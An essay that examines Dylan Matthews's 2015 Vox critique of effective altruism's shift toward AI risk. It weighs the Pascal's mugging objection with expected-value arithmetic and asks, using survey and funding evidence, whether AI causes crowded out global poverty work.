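# Dylan Matthews's 2015 Vox critique of effective altruism's turn to AI risk

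## What Matthews saw at the conference and what he argued

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its early members mostly gave to charities fighting disease and poverty in poor countries. By 2015 some of them had concluded that the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mattered more. In August of that year Dylan Matthews, a reporter for the American news site Vox, attended the movement's largest conference and wrote that he came away worried. His article started an argument about AI, charity and the movement's character. Matthews conceded in April 2026 that he had been wrong about AI, though AI was only part of his complaint.

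### Effective altruism in mid-2015

An outsider discovering effective altruism in 2015 would probably have come across GiveWell first. GiveWell's staff look for cheap, well-evidenced ways to reduce extreme poverty, then for nonprofits that deliver them and could use more money. Bed nets against malaria met that standard but microloans did not, according to HuffPost's preview of the conference, *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*. GiveWell moved $28 million to its recommended charities in 2014.

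Jeff Kaufman, a member of the movement who spoke at the conference, gave some prices in his talk, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). By GiveWell's very rough estimates, it cost about $2,300 to save a life with bed nets and about $75 to buy someone a year of healthy life with deworming tablets. Britain's National Health Service would pay up to about $50,000 for the same year of health, more than 600 times as much, and gaps of that size were the movement's most persuasive argument.

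Other groups focused on donors. Giving What We Can asked people to pledge at least 10% of their lifetime income. 80,000 Hours advised young people on careers and sometimes suggested "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Matt Wage, another speaker at the conference, had turned down a postgraduate place at Oxford for a trading job on Wall Street. In his first year there, he gave away more than $100,000, about half of his pretax income.

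Animal welfare came next. American farms raise over nine billion animals a year for slaughter, nearly all on factory farms, and even large animal charities spent little on them. Effective altruists see an opportunity to do good where there is a lot of suffering and little funding.

A smaller group worried about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Such risks include pandemics and asteroids, but the newest and strangest was AI. Matthews would use as his example the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that worked on the mathematics of making very capable AI safe. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million, with a similar sum for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Larger funding had only just arrived. In January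 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research.

These people ended up at the same conference because of cause prioritization, which means deciding which problem deserves the next dollar or hour of work before asking which charity handles it best. In their reply to Matthews, *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organized the conferences, asked whether limited money should go to new HIV drugs, to teaching children who would otherwise never learn to read, or to preventing climate change. They were not surprised that people reached different answers.

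Such comparisons usually use expected value, which you calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. This method gives long shots fair weight, but it also means that a large enough benefit can make up for almost any odds. Human extinction is the largest loss of all, since it also removes everyone who might have lived later. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularized the idea of existential risk, estimated that there could be 10^52 such lives if humanity travels between the stars and learns to run human minds on computers. Much of what bothered Matthews stemmed from that number.

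### The conference at Google

The largest of the three EA Global conferences in 2015 took place at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. The others were in Oxford and Melbourne. The programme in Mountain View was broad. A co-founder of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people in Africa, was due to speak. Nick Cooney talked about animal advocacy, and Kaufman made the case for working on global poverty.

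A panel on 1 August drew the most attention. The moderator's notice, *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI*, described it as about the relationship between effective altruism, "astronomical stakes" and artificial intelligence. The panelists were Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the fullest argument that AI could end humanity; Nate Soares of MIRI; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook; and Musk. Members of the movement sent in questions beforehand. Their questions included whether AI safety needed money or researchers more, why there was not more discussion of how to regulate, delay or stop AI development, and what the panelists were doing about the movement's charity evaluators, who still hesitated to recommend AI safety to donors.

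Matthews called the panel the "most hyped event" of the weekend, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) recorded. Hutchinson and her colleague pointed out that the audience had just heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money toward education, development and renewable energy. Their correction about the programme is fair, but a programme is a poor guide to what people talk about between sessions. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews recalls that most of his conversations with attendees were about AI risk.

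Matthews had not expected this, because he knew the movement mainly through people who earned to give for global health charities, whom he had written about in the Washington Post, and he also knew that its members cared about animals. AI had come up when he profiled Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project with close ties to GiveWell, but he still thought of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people". Ryan Carey, who wrote one of the first replies, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), said that about half of his own favourite journalism on effective altruism was by Matthews. So the criticism came from a friend of the movement, who liked it for the parts that he now thought were losing out.

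### The article's claims

Vox published *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* on 10 August 2015. Matthews began by praising effective altruism as a powerful idea that had already saved lives. He credited GiveWell with pushing philanthropy toward evidence and away from whim, and wrote that the movement had been "remarkably forward-thinking on factory farming". He was also encouraged by the Humane League, which applied the movement's principles to winning better treatment for farm animals. He made five criticisms.

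1. The case for AI risk rests on tiny probabilities of vast payoffs. Attendees commonly told Matthews that even a minuscule cut in the risk beats anything poverty relief could do, because so many future lives hang on it. He answered that the same logic would oblige you to pay $10 to a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless he casts a spell. This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger's promise is so enormous that an expected-value maximizer must pay up despite hardly believing it. Matthews added that the probabilities in the AI case were "literally just made up", and that the argument assumes unborn people count as much as the living.

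2. AI is displacing work on global poverty. The movement had begun mostly with poverty, Matthews wrote, and was turning more and more to computer science research meant to prevent an AI apocalypse. Multiple attendees told him that, by comparison, global poverty was a "rounding error".

3. Computer scientists have talked themselves into believing that computer science saves the world. Matthews described the movement as "very white, very male" and said that tech workers dominated it. He thought this narrowness produced "intellectual blinders", and that the blinders produced the interest in AI.

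4. AI safety research might raise the risk. Matthews found it hard to think of any way to tackle the problem in 2015 other than doing more AI research, which could itself bring the catastrophe closer.

5. Too much effort goes into growing the movement and too little into helping anyone.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, but people on both sides often treated an answer to one as an answer to the rest. The argument from tiny probabilities has to be judged on its reasoning. Whether poverty charities lost out depends on what donors and volunteers would otherwise have done. The suspicion about computer scientists concerns how far to trust them, but people can have a selfish motive for a belief and still be right.

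Matthews also spent a paragraph on AI itself. He was unsure that human-level AI was possible, and he doubted that intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. He asked whether AI systems might remain tools with no goals of their own, and what it would even mean for a machine to be "friendly". Carey replied that humans gained dominion over other animals through intelligence, and that a powerful enough tool would still let one person rule everyone else.

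GiveWell's staff raised several of the same doubts in an overview of AI risk published that month. They could not say when human-level AI might arrive, they thought useful tools might well come before goal-seeking agents, and they wrote that superior intelligence with a bad goal would not necessarily end in domination. They also noted that a fairly small gain in intelligence over our ancestors seems to have made an enormous difference to what humans could do, though an analogy from one species is only suggestive. GiveWell's staff still disagreed with Matthews. They thought the danger was plausible and the stakes were extremely large, so the uncertainty was itself a reason to prepare.

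### The objection to movement-building

The fifth claim has little to do with AI. Effective altruists use "meta" for work that helps other people do good, such as evaluating charities, recruiting donors or running conferences. Tyler Alterman, the president of EA Global, explained its appeal to HuffPost when asked why someone who had written a book on charisma was on the programme. He said that recruiting very talented people to work on the most important problems can do more good than working on the problems yourself, so anything that makes you a better recruiter is "a major multiplier".

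Recruiting is appealing because it can multiply a person's impact. If a year of recruiting brings in three people who would otherwise have done nothing comparable, and each then does a year of useful work, the recruiter has tripled the value of that year. By 2015 the movement had staff working on recruitment. MacAskill (2015), in *Assessing EA Outreach's media coverage in 2014*, described a project within the Centre for Effective Altruism whose main purpose was to grow and strengthen the community. Alterman was one of its four leaders, as was Kerry Vaughan, who gave a conference talk on what the movement could become and what might destroy it.

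Matthews replied that "ultimately you have to stop being meta". Ball (2021) picked out this passage years later in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*. Matthews wrote that taking meta-charity too far produces a movement that is very good at expanding itself but not necessarily any good at helping people. In the example above, the three recruits triple the value of the year only if they do something useful. If they become recruiters as well, the benefit depends on the people they recruit, who may become recruiters in turn.

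This objection cannot apply to all meta work, because Matthews praised GiveWell, which is also a meta-charity. GiveWell doesn't distribute bed nets itself, but people can count the money that reaches net distributors on its advice, while recruitment has no such clear measure. MacAskill acknowledged this problem with one part of the growth strategy, the pursuit of press coverage. The team found its value "highly unclear" and thought it might generate a lot of noise and little else.

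Kaufman had made a stronger version of the argument at the conference. He agreed that the movement should put substantial effort into growth, but he rejected the plan of growing first and helping later because he did not believe that an organization built for growth could switch to helping. He also thought feedback on growth was limited, since it is hard to tell what made someone become an effective altruist, though he believed there was enough to make progress. His own rule was to split his efforts 50-50 between growing the movement and doing good directly. He did not explain how he arrived at that ratio, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive it. But the rule does ensure that some of the helping happens now, which is most of what Matthews was asking for.

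### Reception

The article spread fast, and Matthews's criticisms were gathering thousands of shares on social media by the time Carey replied within two days. The Chronicle of Philanthropy summarized the piece for charity professionals on 11 August. NextBillion, a site about business and development, reprinted the opening on 12 August, and Philanthropy Daily (2015) ran the "rounding error" passage the same day.

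Scott Alexander also responded on 12 August, in the Slate Star Codex post *Stop Adding Zeroes*, which dealt mainly with the argument about probabilities. He was friendly toward Matthews, placing him "firmly underneath the effective-altruist tent" because of his writing about animals. Hutchinson and her colleague were even more conciliatory, calling the article well worth reading and accepting that there was "some truth" in his description of the movement as self-congratulatory. Neither Carey nor Alexander addressed the complaint about movement-building. A commenter under Carey's post objected that the article was mainly about the movement as a whole and that AI was only one of Matthews's concerns.

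A few months later Robert Wiblin, another speaker at the conference, was still rebutting the line about computer science majors in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*. The article seems to have done little damage to the cause, though this is based on one person's impression. In October a commenter in the forum thread *Has their been an evaluation of the impact of EA Global yet?* wrote that the article had made AI risk seem weird but had left no lasting bad impression.

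Matthews recalls that most of the effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad. As a "deeply conflict-averse person", he found this hard, though he still thought he had a point. The conference had been on the record, so reporters could quote what they heard there. By his account, that rule changed for every later EA Global because of him.

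## Is the case for AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

Matthews objected that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate the expected value of AI safety work, and that such calculations give absurd advice anyway. His first objection fails on his own numbers. The second is a real problem that philosophers still debate, but people can make a case for AI safety work that avoids it.

### The mugger and the wizard

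Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, gave the puzzle its name. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) worried about formal versions of Occam's razor, which give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it. But a short program can describe an enormous number. In the notation he used, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, while 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and it takes only one more symbol to write. So a stranger can promise vastly more with little added complexity, and the payoff grows much faster than the probability shrinks.

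Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the next day. Pascal refuses. When the mugger offers more, Pascal becomes more doubtful. He might give 1-in-1,000 odds of ever seeing 100 livres, but much worse odds of seeing 20,000, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing these odds, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 days for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

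Pascal is safe as long as his doubts can grow with the size of the promised payoff. If he commits to a single probability for every promise, the mugger can name a payoff large enough to outweigh his doubt.

In the passage that Ball excerpted, Matthews supposes there is a 10^-17 percent chance that his $10 wizard is telling the truth. With 10^52 future lives at stake, giving him the $10 would still save at least 10^32 lives in expectation. Unlike the mugger's payoff, the wizard's wasn't invented to overcome anyone's doubts. Bostrom based the 10^52 figure on an argument about stars and computers. But if a method implies that you should pay the wizard, it has a problem wherever the number came from. Dylan Balfour, a philosopher at Edinburgh, later combined the two stories in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, in which a mugger uses research on existential risk to exploit Pascal's descendant.

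### Counting the zeros

Scott Alexander quoted the core of Matthews's argument at length on Slate Star Codex, including the lines that Matthews took from Bostrom. Bostrom gave his estimate of future lives only a 1% chance of being correct. He then valued cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. This was an understatement, since multiplying his own figures gives 10^30. Matthews understated the claim much further by writing that the cut would save 100 billion *more* lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people, where Bostrom had written 100 billion *times* as many.

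The argument that Matthews was attacking has four premises:

1. If humanity survives, there could be 10^52 future lives.
2. Those lives matter as much as ours.
3. You should give where you save the most lives in expectation.
4. A gift to MIRI reduces the risk of extinction by some tiny amount.

He mostly went after the fourth. Perhaps $1,000 to MIRI cuts the risk by 10^-17, he wrote, in which case it saves an expected 10^35 lives and is a brilliant donation. Or perhaps it cuts the risk by 10^-65 and saves 10^-13 lives, which is next to nothing. He didn't believe that anyone could tell which. (Alexander read the smaller figure as 10^-66, but Matthews's own answer of 10^-13 lives implies 10^-65.)

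In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the case from future lives, takes bed nets as the alternative open to an altruist. He uses GiveWell's 2021 estimate that $5,000 spent on nets saves a life. At that price, $1,000 saves 0.2 lives. The $1,000 gift to MIRI does better if it cuts the risk by more than 0.2 ÷ 10^52, which is 2 × 10^-53. Matthews's larger figure is well above that threshold, and his smaller one is far below it.

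Suppose you have no idea which figure is right and give each a 50% chance. The expected number of lives saved is half of 10^35 plus half of almost nothing, or 5 × 10^34. If you instead spread your belief evenly over every exponent between −17 and −65, which is roughly what one commenter under *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* thought Matthews had in mind, the expected number is still about 9 × 10^32. Bed nets save more lives in expectation only if you give the larger figure a probability below about 2 in 10^36. Matthews would have to be extremely confident that the larger figure is wrong, yet he says he can't tell.

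So not knowing the exponent doesn't defeat the argument. Matthews's case would be stronger if a donation were just as likely to raise the risk as to lower it. Otherwise he needs a reason to distrust these calculations altogether, and the only one he offers is the wizard example.

The argument also doesn't depend much on the second premise. Ryan Carey, who wrote the response, pointed out that future people don't have to count equally. If each of the next dozen generations mattered only 10% as much as ours, together they would still matter more than everyone now living.

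### Alexander's tornado and Carey's coin

Alexander thought Matthews didn't grasp how small a probability like 10^-66 is. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the sky. A meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then settles on his face, reporting that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second week in a row. Alexander multiplied the odds and got 10^-65. Anyone who takes 10^-66 seriously, he wrote, must think this story is ten times as likely as a $1,000 donation averting disaster. With the exponent corrected, the two are equally likely, but that hardly helps Matthews's argument.

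Alexander's rule that "nothing is ever 10^-66" is wrong, though. The chance of getting any particular order when shuffling a pack of cards is about 10^-68. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, says he would happily assign a probability below 10^-100 to the hypothesis that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. There are countless such stories about the future, most of them exclude one another, and their probabilities can't add up to more than one. But Alexander seems right about a research charity because, unlike an arbitrary story, it has staff who are trying to solve the problem, and people who try to solve problems sometimes do.

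He also argued that made-up numbers are useful when the conclusion survives large errors in them. 80,000 Hours had estimated that a doctor saves the equivalent of four years of healthy life per year of work, while donating 10% of a doctor's salary to the best charities could save 300. Even if the estimate for the doctor were fifty times too low, the donation would still do more good. This is a good defence of rough estimates in general, but here it rules out 10^-65 and leaves 10^-17. Donating on the basis of 10^-17 is close to paying the wizard.

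Alexander admitted that the argument was shaky and said that people worried about AI seldom used it. Carey added that MIRI had rejected it years earlier, and that Yudkowsky had presented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, never as advice. But Matthews had been reporting what attendees told him, and another attendee wrote under Carey's post that people at the conference "definitely used this reasoning". Someone else in the thread replied that if the argument was annoying people even at EA Global, they should probably stop using it.

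Carey's main reply was that Matthews had confused uncertainty with disbelief. Carey wrote that if you're unsure whether human-level AI is possible or would have power over people, your guess should be nearer 50% than zero. He cited surveys in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI arriving by some date between 2035 and 2050.

A donation helps only if several such uncertain claims are all true, so their probabilities multiply. One commenter wanted evidence that human-level AI would lead to something far more powerful, that this would be bad, and that anyone could change the outcome. The person who replied to him conceded that the last was harder to show. By 2015 the field had some interesting theory, millions of dollars and a few meetings with governments, but it had not yet shown how to make AI safe. Even so, it would take many uncertain claims to reach probabilities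 as small as Matthews's. If each had a 50% chance of being true, twenty would leave a chance of about one in a million, and it would take 57 to reach 10^-17 and 216 to reach 10^-65.

### Where to stop trusting the sum

Some thinkers have proposed ignoring any probability below a cut-off. Thorstad lists cut-offs of around 10^-5 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10^-6 from the mathematician Émile Borel and 5 × 10^-16 from the philosopher Bradley Monton. With any of these, you would refuse the wizard, but you would also ignore a donation that cuts the risk by 10^-17.

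Three years before the conference, Robert Wiblin's *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012) argued against ignoring probabilities below a cut-off. If one person's chance of success at a project is below the cut-off, a hundred people considering the same project have about a hundred times the chance, which might put them above it. Under the rule, the group should then go ahead even though each member, deciding alone, should not take part.

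He compared work on existential risk with political campaigning. He estimated that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of swinging the result, and nobody calls volunteering a Pascal's mugging. He guessed that a talented person who spent a whole career on preventing a global catastrophe had a chance only ten or a hundred times smaller, or between one in a million and one in a billion.

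The comparison shows that a small chance of a large benefit isn't absurd in itself. It gives weaker support to Wiblin's guess about catastrophes, because anyone can check election odds against past results. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell drew this distinction in a comment on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis 2022). Chappell would act on odds of one in a trillion if good astronomical data showed that a new telescope programme had that chance of averting extinction. He distrusts probabilities that are "more or less made up" and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and he would discount them roughly in proportion to the promised benefit. This is a better form of Matthews's complaint. If your doubts grow as fast as the promised benefit, as Pascal's did at first, the size of the benefit no longer settles the matter.

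### Counting only the living

A simpler way to avoid the mugging is to count only people who are already alive. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015. If extinction would kill all of them, $1,000 to MIRI beats bed nets when it reduces the risk by more than 0.2 ÷ 7.3 billion, or about 3 × 10^-11. For MIRI's whole annual budget of about $1 million, the required reduction is roughly 1 in 36 million. That is still small, but people can argue about it using evidence on AI, research and what money buys.

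Wiblin took this route after the conference. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, set out what someone in the field might believe:

- There is a 10% chance of superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
- Five suitable people who spend their careers on it raise the odds of a solution by 1% of that, or 0.3 percentage points. They would have added about 20% to the effort under way at the time.

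Multiplying these gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% per person. If a solution would save everyone alive, that's an expected 438,000 lives per career, without counting future generations. Wiblin was happy for critics to call the numbers far too optimistic, as long as that was what they were arguing about.

Wiblin's figures do look optimistic. His 2015 illustration gives each researcher between 60 and 60,000 times the chance he had guessed in 2012. The two posts don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap gives some support to Matthews's charge that people were making the probabilities up. If the 2015 figure is a thousand times too high, a research career saves about 438 lives, and saving that many with bed nets would cost $2.2 million. Matt Wage, the trader who gave away $100,000 in his first year on Wall Street, would take about 22 years to donate that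 much at the same rate. So whether someone should become a safety researcher or a donor to malaria charities depends on whether Wiblin's figure was too high by a factor of a hundred or ten thousand, which nobody could have known in 2015.

A later estimate also makes the comparison between AI spending and bed nets close. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who argue for giving priority to the far future, suggested that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Counting only the people alive in 2015, that would save an expected 73,000 lives. The same money spent on bed nets would save 200,000 lives, if the cost stayed at $5,000 a life on that scale. Greaves and MacAskill meant their figure as a lower bound, so AI spending could still save more, but at the bound itself it does so only if future people are counted. The Global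 Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reports that they considered the charge of chasing tiny probabilities one of the most pressing objections to their view.

### How many future people?

Thorstad thinks that the usual estimates of how many people could live in the future are far too high, even for someone who accepts expected value. They typically assume that if humanity survives the present danger, it will fill all the time and space available. But extinction is a risk in every century. If that risk is a constant r, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r) ÷ r. Many people who worry about existential risk put it near 20% for this century, and at that rate the expected number is four. Bostrom's cautious scenario, in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, has 10^16 future lives. Thorstad's correction reduces that to 4 billion, fewer than were alive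 in 2015.

He also doubts that populations will grow to fill the space. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and he cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears of at most 30 billion more births if fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman. The bar for the $1,000 gift depends heavily on whom you count:

| Lives at stake | Cut in risk at which $1,000 matches bed nets |
|---|---|
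| 7.3 billion alive in 2015 | 3 × 10^-11 |
| The living plus 30 billion future births | 5 × 10^-12 |
| 10^16 (Bostrom's Earthbound scenario) | 2 × 10^-17 |
| 10^52 (Bostrom's larger estimate) | 2 × 10^-53 |

If the future holds 10^16 lives, the donation that Matthews called brilliant, which cuts the probability of extinction by 10^-17, does slightly worse than giving the same amount to bed nets. However, the estimate of 10^52 lives includes digital minds, which Thorstad leaves out of his population estimates.

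The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replied in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that the corrections are too small to matter. The blogger gives a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state with almost no risk of extinction, and a 10% chance of surviving everything else until then. Together, these divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100. A 1% chance that people would choose to fill space with happy minds divides it by another 100, so a starting figure of 10^52 falls only to 10^48.

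The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the 10% and the 1%, and the post contains little evidence for either. Thorstad answered that bold claims about the far future start with a negligible probability, and their supporters have to argue for a higher one. The claim here is that the risk is high now, will fall ten-thousandfold or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Chappell, whom Thorstad was also criticizing, protested that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and that a safer future is much more credible than one of compulsory carols. It surely is more credible, but its probability could still be far below 1%. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that any chance at all of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected value infinite. This repeats the mugger's trick of raising the payoff once the probability is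 fixed, and a commenter noted that it would make every other option infinitely valuable too.

### The risk and the donor's share of it

By 2026 people in AI safety were mostly talking about much larger probabilities. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan (2026) asked some of them how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade. They gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%, but nobody said one in a sextillion. Brennan, who puts the figure at perhaps 1%, points out that about 1% of people have red hair, and that we have no trouble reasoning about chances of that size.

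This is a good reason for governments to regulate AI, as Brennan wants, but it isn't enough for a donor to decide what to do. Suppose astronomers announced a 50% chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth. The danger would now be real, but the wizard's offer would be no better than before, because your $10 would be no more likely to stop the asteroid. A commenter on Brennan's post who works in AI safety made the same point, that the risk may be substantial while a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

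Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, has the best answer to this. Airline pilots train for engine failures that most of them will never face, and one pilot who skips a session barely changes the odds of a crash, yet we admire the pilots who train. Lewis proposes that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging at odds of one in a million or better, and he thinks that odds of 10^-10 are reasonably suspect. A $1,000 donation that does only as much expected good as bed nets has a 3 × 10^-11 chance of making the difference, which is lower still. But $37 million given at the same rate has a one in a million chance, and Lewis would let people count their efforts together where it is reasonable to describe them that way. It usually is for a charity, because its donors are all paying for the same research.

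At $5,000 per life saved, saving 7.3 billion lives with bed nets would cost $36.5 trillion. By that standard, removing a 1% risk to those lives is worth about $365 billion, and removing a 10% risk is worth ten times as much. If you think that safety research could remove Brennan's 1% for less than $365 billion, and that your donation would do its proportional share, then giving to AI safety does more good than giving to bed nets, even if you count only people alive today. If you think that nobody in 2015 knew what research to fund, then bed nets were the better choice, whether or not the case for AI risk is a Pascal's mugging.

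## Did AI risk crowd out work on global poverty?

Matthews's second complaint was that effective altruists' turn to AI risk hurt work on global poverty, which could be true even if AI safety research was the better use of money. Poverty work could get less attention in talks, conversations and career choices. It could get a smaller share of the money even as the total grew, or it could get fewer dollars. The people who do it could also lose the respect of their peers. Matthews was right that attention was shifting to AI, and the largest funder later shifted much of its money too. But the total going to GiveWell's charities grew enormously. The evidence on respect is thin, though most of it supports him.

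### Who was talking about AI

Scott Alexander thought that Matthews had mistaken equal treatment for dominance. In the Slate Star Codex post *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), he argued that people ignored AI risk almost everywhere else, so a movement that gave it an ordinary seat at the table would look obsessed with it. He had some counts to back this up:

- Of 813 effective altruists who answered the latest survey, 77 had donated to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.
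- Respondents to the same survey put global poverty first among ten causes. AI risk came fifth, other existential risks seventh and the rest of the far future last.
- The programme in Mountain View listed about thirty events. One was explicitly about AI, and two more were about existential risk in general.

By these measures, AI didn't dominate the movement in mid-2015. But Alexander hadn't been at the conference, where most of Matthews's conversations were about AI. Alexander attributed the AI panel's special billing to famous speakers like Musk. The survey also wasn't a random sample. Alexander said that only the AI risk sites had publicized it well. If so, it overstated interest in AI, which strengthens his point. On the other hand, the survey split worries about the long-term future across three of the ten options, which may have lowered each one's ranking.

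A commenter called Jiro made a better objection, that one year's figures can't refute Matthews's claim that the movement was becoming "more and more" about AI. If a quarter of doctors believed in homeopathy, Jiro wrote, many people would say that it was taking over medicine. Alexander replied that existential risk had been part of the movement from the start, and he was willing to bet that its share was falling as new kinds of people joined. He admitted that he couldn't plot a trend from a single survey.

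He would have lost the bet, because over the next five years respondents' ratings of global poverty fell steadily while their ratings of AI risk rose. Rethink Charity, which ran the 2019 survey, found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. So about 24% of all respondents had left global poverty, though some others will have moved towards it. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025), global health and poverty dominated the early surveys but by 2024 shared the top of the ratings with AI risk.

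Career advice moved in the same direction, and 80,000 Hours shifted its focus further towards AI in 2025. Advisers who spend more time with future AI researchers have less for future malaria researchers, so poverty work probably lost some people this way. It is hard to say how many of the people who went into AI would otherwise have gone into global health.

### "Rounding error"

Matthews objected to attendees' attitude as much as their budgets when he reported that they called global poverty a "rounding error". Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism rejected the phrase, writing that dismissing the suffering of people in poverty was not defensible. They also argued that someone who cares mostly about the distant future should still want to reduce poverty now, because healthier people get more education and produce more, which permanently raises living standards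 and reduces conflict. They described the movement as broad, with only a minority focused on AI, and named four organizations that concentrated on poor countries, including GiveWell and Giving What We Can.

Their reply matters because it shows what two staff members at a central organization thought, but it isn't evidence of what attendees thought. The argument about living standards also doesn't fully answer the "rounding error" remark. Someone who reached that conclusion by counting 10^52 future lives would want to know how much a healthier generation reduces the risk of extinction, and Hutchinson and her colleague didn't offer an estimate.

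Alexander read people who talked this way more charitably. He put the world's giving to global poverty at about $50 billion a year and the total budget for AI risk at less than $5 million, so people who say to give everything to AI may only mean that it should get more than one ten-thousandth of the money. That view is reasonable and compatible with thinking that poverty deserves nearly all of it. But "rounding error" compares the two problems, and it would be a strange way to say that the next dollar should go to AI. Alexander also compared AI's budget with the whole world's giving, while Matthews was writing about one movement. GiveWell had moved $28 million the year before, and $5 million is nearly a fifth of that.

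Other people had noticed the same attitude outside the conference. The commenter who told Ryan Carey that the article was about more than AI hadn't been able to attend, but wrote that poverty was "increasingly marginalised and dismissed" in the movement at large. The commenter also made the more serious charge that some organizations led their publicity with poverty to recruit people whom they could then direct to other causes, but declined to name any, so there is no way to check this. Jeff Kaufman, who was defending the movement, conceded that people in it sometimes "get obnoxious and dismiss other people's causes".

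The 2019 survey offers some indirect evidence. Rethink Charity found that more involved groups generally gave poverty a lower priority and long-term causes a higher one. This could be because organizations steered recruits away from poverty, or because people heard the arguments for AI and found them convincing. Rethink Charity warned against inferring too large a relationship, since the survey measured people's priorities imperfectly. Still, the most involved people tend to run the organizations and speak at the conferences, so if they give poverty a lower priority than newcomers do, the people working on it are likely to notice.

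### Would the money have gone to poverty?

Kaufman thought that AI risk advocates were wrong. He objected in his conference talk that nobody in the field could tell whether they were making progress. Researchers might prove theorems that they thought would make AI safe, and mathematicians might admire the work, but the researchers would have no way to find out if the theorems were the wrong ones.

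Even so, Kaufman didn't think AI risk was costing poverty charities much. In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), he argued that if donors to AI risk had never heard of effective altruism, they would mostly have spent the money on themselves, as most people do. Some donors did switch from Oxfam to MIRI, but he believed that far more people had joined the movement and given much more to poverty charities as a result. He didn't present any data for this, though it is plausible for people who went from giving nothing to pledging 10% of their income.

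Kaufman, however, compared the movement with no movement at all, while Matthews was worried about a good movement going wrong. Suppose effective altruism persuades someone to give $6,000 a year to a charity that distributes bed nets, and two years later she switches her donations to MIRI. Without the movement, the charity would have received nothing from her, so it is $12,000 better off. But if the movement had stuck to poverty and she had stayed in it, the charity would have kept getting $6,000 a year. She therefore counts as a success by Kaufman's standard but a loss by Matthews's. The 2019 survey suggests that quite a few people made a similar switch, at least in which cause they thought was most important.

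Without AI risk, the movement would also have lost the people who joined because of it and ended up giving to other causes. Alexander argued harder than almost anyone for taking AI risk seriously, yet less than a third of his donations went to AI-related causes. It isn't obvious which effect was larger, and I doubt anyone could have measured the difference in 2015.

Kaufman's argument doesn't work for a foundation. Much of the movement's money came from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through Open Philanthropy. They had signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. They were going to give the money away anyway, so what went to AI safety could have gone to poverty charities.

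### What the largest funder did

In 2015 nearly all of that money was still going elsewhere. Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in the comments on Alexander's post that Open Philanthropy had put $1 million into the AI grant programme Musk was backing and, the previous week, had given $25 million to GiveDirectly. He added that its staff ranked biosecurity ahead of AI among catastrophic risks, and that Giving What We Can still recommended only poverty charities. Shulman thought any shift consisted of Open Philanthropy "getting a little bit involved in AI", more interest in catastrophic risks around the Centre for Effective Altruism, and perhaps more people at events who cared about AI.

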